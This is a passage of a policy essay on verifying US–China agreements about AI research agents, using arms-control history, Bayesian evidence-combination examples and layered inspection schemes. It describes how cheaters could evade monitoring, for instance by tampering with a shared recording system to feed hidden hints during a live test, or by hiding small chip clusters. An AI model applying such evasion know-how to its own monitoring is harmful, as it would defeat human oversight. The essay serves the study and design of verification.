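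An AI laboratory might likewise close a room to inspectors because it contains an unrelated military project, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of cheating. The two sides should agree before the inspection which rooms are open and how they will interpret a refusal.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military site killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when one of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected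 to Britain.

In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermenters and a chamber suited to testing explosives, and their hosts offered a civilian explanation for everything. At one institute a laboratory worker told them about work with smallpox, but a senior official then denied it. The visitors left almost certain that the programme was real, but mainly because Pasechnik had told them what to look for.

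Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the country's biological weapons programme in 1992, and that September the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's facilities. In 1993 and 1994 they visited civilian sites in all three countries. Russia used its visits to private drug companies to accuse the West of hiding a programme of its own. The three governments never agreed on terms for military sites, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the visitors. The process had collapsed by the middle of the decade.

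Reciprocal visits gave Russia material for propaganda as well as information. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme, but that the official Soviet report said there was one. An inspector from a rival state may see the truth but have no influence over what their government announces.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

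States could save a great deal of money by limiting their weapons, yet they rarely agree to do so. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason, according to Coe and Vaynman. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival's inspectors see everything, but states refuse because the inspectors might also find weaknesses to exploit. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state much easier to defeat.

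They express this in a model in which one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. In each period, let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let k be the cost of trying, G the gain from succeeding and S the most that the agreement can offer the state for complying. If the small effect of delay is left out, the agreement can deter cheating when

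[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. With S at 2, G at 4 and k at 0.1, monitoring has to detect at least 19% of unfinished attempts if an attempt has a 20% chance of success, and about 58% if the chance is 40%. A technology that rivals can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Security sets an upper limit on τ because more openness also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. Beyond that limit, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the lowest τ that deters cheating is above the limit, no agreement is possible.

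Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could monitor them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so any limit would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were, a problem one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

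The INF negotiations show how the tradeoff between detecting violations and protecting secrets can become less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The later plan was to monitor one factory gate with a sensor, which would miss some violations but expose far fewer secrets. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

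The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, so the theory covers much important history. But it relies on what officials believed or said they believed, and the Soviet generals show that "security" can be an excuse. Politics also matters. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, before both the INF Treaty and the joint nuclear tests.

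The model also assumes that enough inspectors could detect any cheating. Coe and Vaynman suggest that inspectors could have watched every relevant building in Iraq for much less than the war cost. The assumption is much less plausible for software, since no number of inspectors could show that nobody has kept a copy of an AI model.

### Which AI evidence gives away the method

Evidence about AI varies greatly in how much it reveals beyond the fact in dispute. The table gives a rough precedent for each kind.

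| Evidence | What else the verifier learns | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power at a declared site | The site's location and capacity | Counting missile silos from satellites |
| Proof that the research cluster runs the tested model | Almost nothing | Comparing a warhead with a template |
| Score on a closed test | How capable the system is | Measuring a nuclear test |
| Share of chips running agents | The laboratory's priorities | Declaring how many missiles are deployed |
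| Instructions and results of research agents | Plans, failures and methods | Opening a weapons laboratory to visitors |
| Training code and weights | How to build the system, or the system itself | Handing over a warhead's blueprints |

Some of the least sensitive evidence concerns whether a laboratory uses agents at scale. The laboratory could let a rival check how many chips it has and how many of them run agents, without explaining how the agents work. To show that nobody secretly helped the agents, it would have to let someone read the agents' instructions, which contain the research. Evidence that agents speed up progress is also sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

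A leak could also do damage faster than in nuclear arms control. A state that stole a warhead design still needed plutonium and a factory, while a state that learns a better training method can try it the same week on chips it already owns.

Even a list of the sites where autonomous AI research takes place can be dangerous, because under the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues it would also be a list of targets for sabotage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest special hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without being able to locate them accurately. They also point out that a verifier learns nothing new from an inspection if its spies already have the information. Governments could therefore begin with facts that satellites have already revealed, such as the existence and approximate size of the largest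 data centres.

### Is biology the closer parallel?

Most successful agreements limited objects that inspectors could count or events that instruments could record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. AI research capability may also improve between inspections without any change to the inspected building.

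In these respects AI resembles biology more than missiles. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a cluster can serve customers or run research agents. A small culture can grow into a large one, and a model is even easier to copy. In both fields, much of the expertise is in private companies with trade secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system. Another was that the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments would be as unconcerned about a rival's automated research.

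Small-scale AI research is also very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI may even be harder to verify than biology, because a laboratory can delete a model and leave nothing comparable to the physical evidence of a biological accident. In 1992, 13 years after the Sverdlovsk accident, outside scientists mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, which disproved the story about contaminated meat.

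Wider inspection powers might not solve the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has used this right. An accuser may fear being wrong, revealing its sources or provoking a request to inspect its own facilities. A government that suspected a rival of hiding a research agent would have the same worries.

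Those who favour the nuclear comparison reply that advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI depends on it. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a laboratory has to test them on far more chips before relying on them. Harack and colleagues add that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less it can be using in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

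The biological and nuclear comparisons each fit a different part of the dispute. Verifying whether a claimant has a capable research agent is like verifying limits on biological weapons, because the agent is a file that a few chips can run. Verifying whether the claimant runs enough agents to change the balance of power is more like nuclear verification. A verifier could fail to find a cluster of eight chips for years, but such a cluster could support only a few serious experiments at a time.

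The nuclear comparison will become less accurate if software keeps improving, because research that now needs a conspicuous facility will fit into one that outsiders would probably overlook. This is a reason to negotiate soon, since the hardware will probably never be easier for inspectors to find.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 24 November 2026 twelve scholars, including Americans, Britons and Chinese, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how broad goals could become concrete claims that someone can check. It then discusses three ways to check such claims, which are roughly oversight by outside evaluators, cryptographic proofs, and monitoring of infrastructure (chips and data centres).

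Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at different stages of development and need more research and testing. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but experts from both countries have put their names to one list of options, so negotiators would not have to start with a proposal from only one side. The joint nuclear tests of 1988 also began with specialists, although those specialists worked in weapons laboratories and had orders from their governments.

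Official talks have moved more slowly. After a summit in May 2026, Beijing announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington at first made no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The article describes the September summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

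An incident channel could help if, for example, one country's agents broke into the other's computers. But Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An inspection system would probably face the same objection.

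Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That week the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

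Neither meeting's announced results include a limit on automated AI research, a duty to declare it or any right to inspect. The pledge on military decisions would also be very hard to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the pledge would work. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is "involved", and a rival could not tell from outside whether that officer had made a real decision. Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort, but think the same effort could make rules for data centres verifiable.

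An analysis in War on the Rocks considers an agreement of that more promising kind, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it if they feared surprise and neither expected a small lead to last. But if either came to believe that automated research could turn a lead of months into permanent dominance, it would have a strong reason to keep its training runs secret.

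## Combining the evidence in a worked case

A verifier will usually have several pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. The simplest way to combine them is with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, or one chance that the claim is true for every three that it is false. The verifier multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

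Odds of 6 to 1 convert back to a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

### From 25% to 99%

The imaginary state claims to have a system that does research without hidden human help, and its announcement raised the verifier's belief in that claim from 10% to 25%. The verifier then gathers more evidence, starting with the cheapest, and each result favours the claim. The probabilities are invented, and in a real case they would be estimates.

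| Evidence | Probability if the agent exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Published papers whose code reruns correctly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Pass in a live test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Compute records that match the declared use | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
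| Evaluators find no human help in sampled logs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 54 to 1 | 98% |
| Spies find no hidden team of researchers | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 73 to 1 | 99% |

The papers and compute records add little evidence, because a bluffer with good scientists could write such papers and a state with an ordinary data centre could produce similar records. The 99% figure applies only to whether the agent exists, not to whether it has sped up the state's progress.

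Most of the increase comes from the live test, which by itself would raise the verifier's belief from 25% to about 86%. All the other evidence without the test would raise it to 80%. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate that only 5% of bluffers would pass. If 15% would pass, belief after the test is 75% instead of 90%. A verifier with money to spare should probably spend it on closing loopholes in the test before collecting more weak evidence.

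The order of the checks does not affect the final figure, but starting with the cheap ones can save money. If the state failed the live test, the verifier's belief in its claim would drop from 33% to about 5%, and the verifier might decide not to send evaluators.

### When one trick could fool two checks

Multiplying the ratios assumes that a bluffer who gets through one check is no more likely than other bluffers to get through the next. This assumption is often false. Suppose the claimant maintains a single recording system that both monitors the live test and produces the logs the evaluators read. A state that had tampered with it could slip hints to the agent during the test and keep them out of the logs.

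Out of 1,000 bluffers, 50 would pass the test. If the two checks were independent, 10 of those 50 (20%) would also have clean logs. But if 20 of the 50 passed by tampering with the recorder, all 20 would have clean logs, as would six of the other 30, making 26 in total, or 52%. The likelihood ratio for clean logs would fall from 4 to about 1.5, so clean logs would raise belief that the state is not bluffing from 93% to only 95%, instead of 98%. The chance that it is bluffing would be about 1 in 22, rather than 1 in 55.

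More checks that rely on the recorder would not help much, because the 20 tamperers would pass all of them. Even an unlimited number of these checks could not raise the verifier's confidence above about 97%. The verifier needs evidence that the same tampering could not fake, such as traffic records from its own network tap or a private interview with an engineer.

*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to a nuclear inspection involving two imaginary states. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events affect which others, with a probability attached to each link. In the example, the host supplies a pool of information barriers, and the inspectors choose which ones to use on the supposed weapon and which to check for tampering. The model can include the inspectors' judgement that a host would present a fake only if it thought the fake was extremely likely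 to pass.

A bluffing state would likewise be more willing to accept a live test it expected to pass. Suppose every honest claimant agrees to the test but only a quarter of bluffers do, and a fifth of those bluffers pass. Agreeing to the test then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and passing it a ratio of 4.5, which multiply to 18, as in the table. A verifier who counted the agreement as evidence but still assumed only 5% of the remaining bluffers would pass would get 4 × 18 = 72, and would mistakenly raise their belief in the claim from 25% to 96% instead of 86%.

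### When a rival denies it

Now suppose that a rival denies running research agents at scale, and the verifier searches for a hidden site without finding one. If the search had a probability d of finding a site that existed, then

new odds of a hidden site = old odds × (1 − d)

If a search would probably have missed the site, finding nothing barely changes the odds. The detection probability d depends on the site's size, so the verifier should consider different sizes separately. In this example, the verifier starts with a 30% suspicion that a site exists, or 10% for each of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The detection probabilities are guesses that roughly follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

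| Possibility | Before the search | Chance of detection | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden site | 70% | – | 79% |
| Over 100,000 | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Under 10,000 | 10% | 2% | 11% |

Total suspicion falls from 30% to 21%. The very large site is now unlikely, but the probability of a small one has risen slightly, because the search had little chance of finding it and made other possibilities less likely. Repeating the search with similar satellite images would add little if the rival had built underground. If interviews with former staff had an independent 30% chance of exposing a site of any size and also turned up nothing, suspicion would fall to about 16%.

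The detection probabilities are hard to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled covert AI projects as part of a proposed deal between the United States and China. In *additional research for plan a*, the group says that many of its team had different intuitions about such projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

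High detection rates can also be falsely reassuring. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million worldwide, so the missing 1.5% would be roughly 300,000 chips, enough for three of the 100,000-chip sites in the earlier examples.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* says that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not declare a state free of undeclared nuclear facilities if the state has granted it only basic inspection rights. AI inspectors who find nothing could show similar caution by stating how large a site they would probably have found. "We had an 80% chance of finding a site of 100,000 chips" is more useful to a government than "we found no evidence of a programme".

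### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Each layer is supposed to answer four questions:

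- Did the declared chips do the work their owner described?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did those chips do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared chips?

A cheater will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheater builds the hidden site. The chance of catching that cheater is about 20%, and more sensors at declared sites would not improve it. A cheater could also combine small violations, such as using some spare time on declared chips and running a modest hidden cluster.

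Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. But if the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, the chance is only 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

The layers are probably only partly independent. Network taps and sensors would both rely on small trusted computer clusters to analyse their data, so a compromised cluster could defeat both. The three layers that depend on people would all be weak against a small, loyal team. However, the technical and human layers support each other, because defeating the technical ones takes specialists who might talk. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could plausibly approach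 many of them.

Automation leaves fewer human engineers who could report a violation, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating laboratory could remove this training, but whoever removed it might report the violation.

Until engineers have built and tested the technical equipment, states would have to rely mainly on the layers that depend on people.

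The six layers do not have to guarantee detection. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work against a state that cheats only if it thinks it can get away with it. They quote George Shultz, then US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty did not offer "absolute, 100 percent verification" but that its "successive layers of procedures" were enough.

### When the answer comes too late

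Checks take time, so the system may change before the verifier gets an answer. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples during a six-month investigation. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that catching a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

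Suppose a state that truthfully denied having a research agent has a 5% chance of acquiring one each month. A verifier who was 95% sure in March that the state had none should be only about 70% sure by September. To stay at least 80% sure, the verifier would need to recheck about every three months.

The verifier could save time by running several checks at once. If a live test takes four weeks to arrange and carry out, compute accounting six and an evaluator's visit eight, running them in turn takes 18 weeks and running them together takes eight. The verifier can then no longer save money by stopping after a cheap check, but the time saved may be worth more.

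Negotiating access from scratch for every dispute would take longer still, so the two sides would need a standing arrangement. A reasonable schedule might be:

| What to repeat | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and rerunning logged work | Every week | The claimant needs to store sensitive data only briefly |
| Accounting for chips by type of use | Every month | A laboratory's use of agents can double in a month |
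| Committing to the weights | With every new or updated model | An old commitment does not cover new weights |
| Live test with fresh tasks | Every three months, and for each major new model | Abilities grow quickly, and used tasks may leak |
| Searching for new sites | Every three months | Large sites take months to build |
| Revising limits and definitions | Every six months | Better software makes fixed limits looser |

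The live tests would be the hardest to maintain. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The two sides would therefore have to pay experts to keep writing new tasks.

Resident inspectors could avoid some of the delay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks, and question employees about their work. Rivals might admit inspectors to data centres before research offices, where inspectors could learn more secrets.

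Daley recommends that engineers start testing candidate methods now, in short cycles, so they can revise the methods as AI changes. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, far longer than an AI agreement could wait.

### How sure a government needs to be

The earlier rule, to act when p exceeds B/(B+M), gives a different threshold for each decision because the harms from a false alarm (B) and from a miss (M) vary.

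A state loses little by opening talks if its rival turns out to have no research agent, so the 10% threshold for precautions with little downside could apply here too. In the first example, the announcement alone was enough to meet that threshold.

**Matching a pause** requires more confidence. Suppose the rival says it has stopped running research agents and asks the verifier's state to stop too. Pausing while the rival secretly continues might do four times as much harm as rejecting an honest offer, so the verifier would need to be at least 80% sure that the offer is honest. It would be 79% sure that the rival had no hidden site after the satellite search above, and 84% sure after the interviews. Much of the remaining doubt concerns small sites, which could do less damage, so the true threshold may be lower than 80%. The verifier would still have to check that the declared sites had stopped.

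Accusing a rival of cheating could destroy an agreement, expose intelligence sources and make later warnings less credible. If a false accusation would do 19 times as much harm as staying silent about a real violation, an accusation is justified only when the probability of cheating is above 95%. Starting from the 16% suspicion left after the interviews, the verifier would need new evidence that is about 100 times as likely to appear if the rival had cheated as if it had not. A photograph of an unusual building would not be enough, but documents from a defector might be.

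A verifier whose confidence falls between these thresholds can take smaller steps. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then requesting more intrusive access. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the rival temporarily switch off some or all of its declared AI chips. Each refusal or explanation would provide new evidence.

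Experts can estimate how likely a method is to detect cheating, but governments must decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than results from seismology. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

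Opponents of the full ban could always describe another way to cheat and argue that any remaining doubt was unacceptable. States negotiating over research agents could make this harder by agreeing on thresholds before seeing any results.
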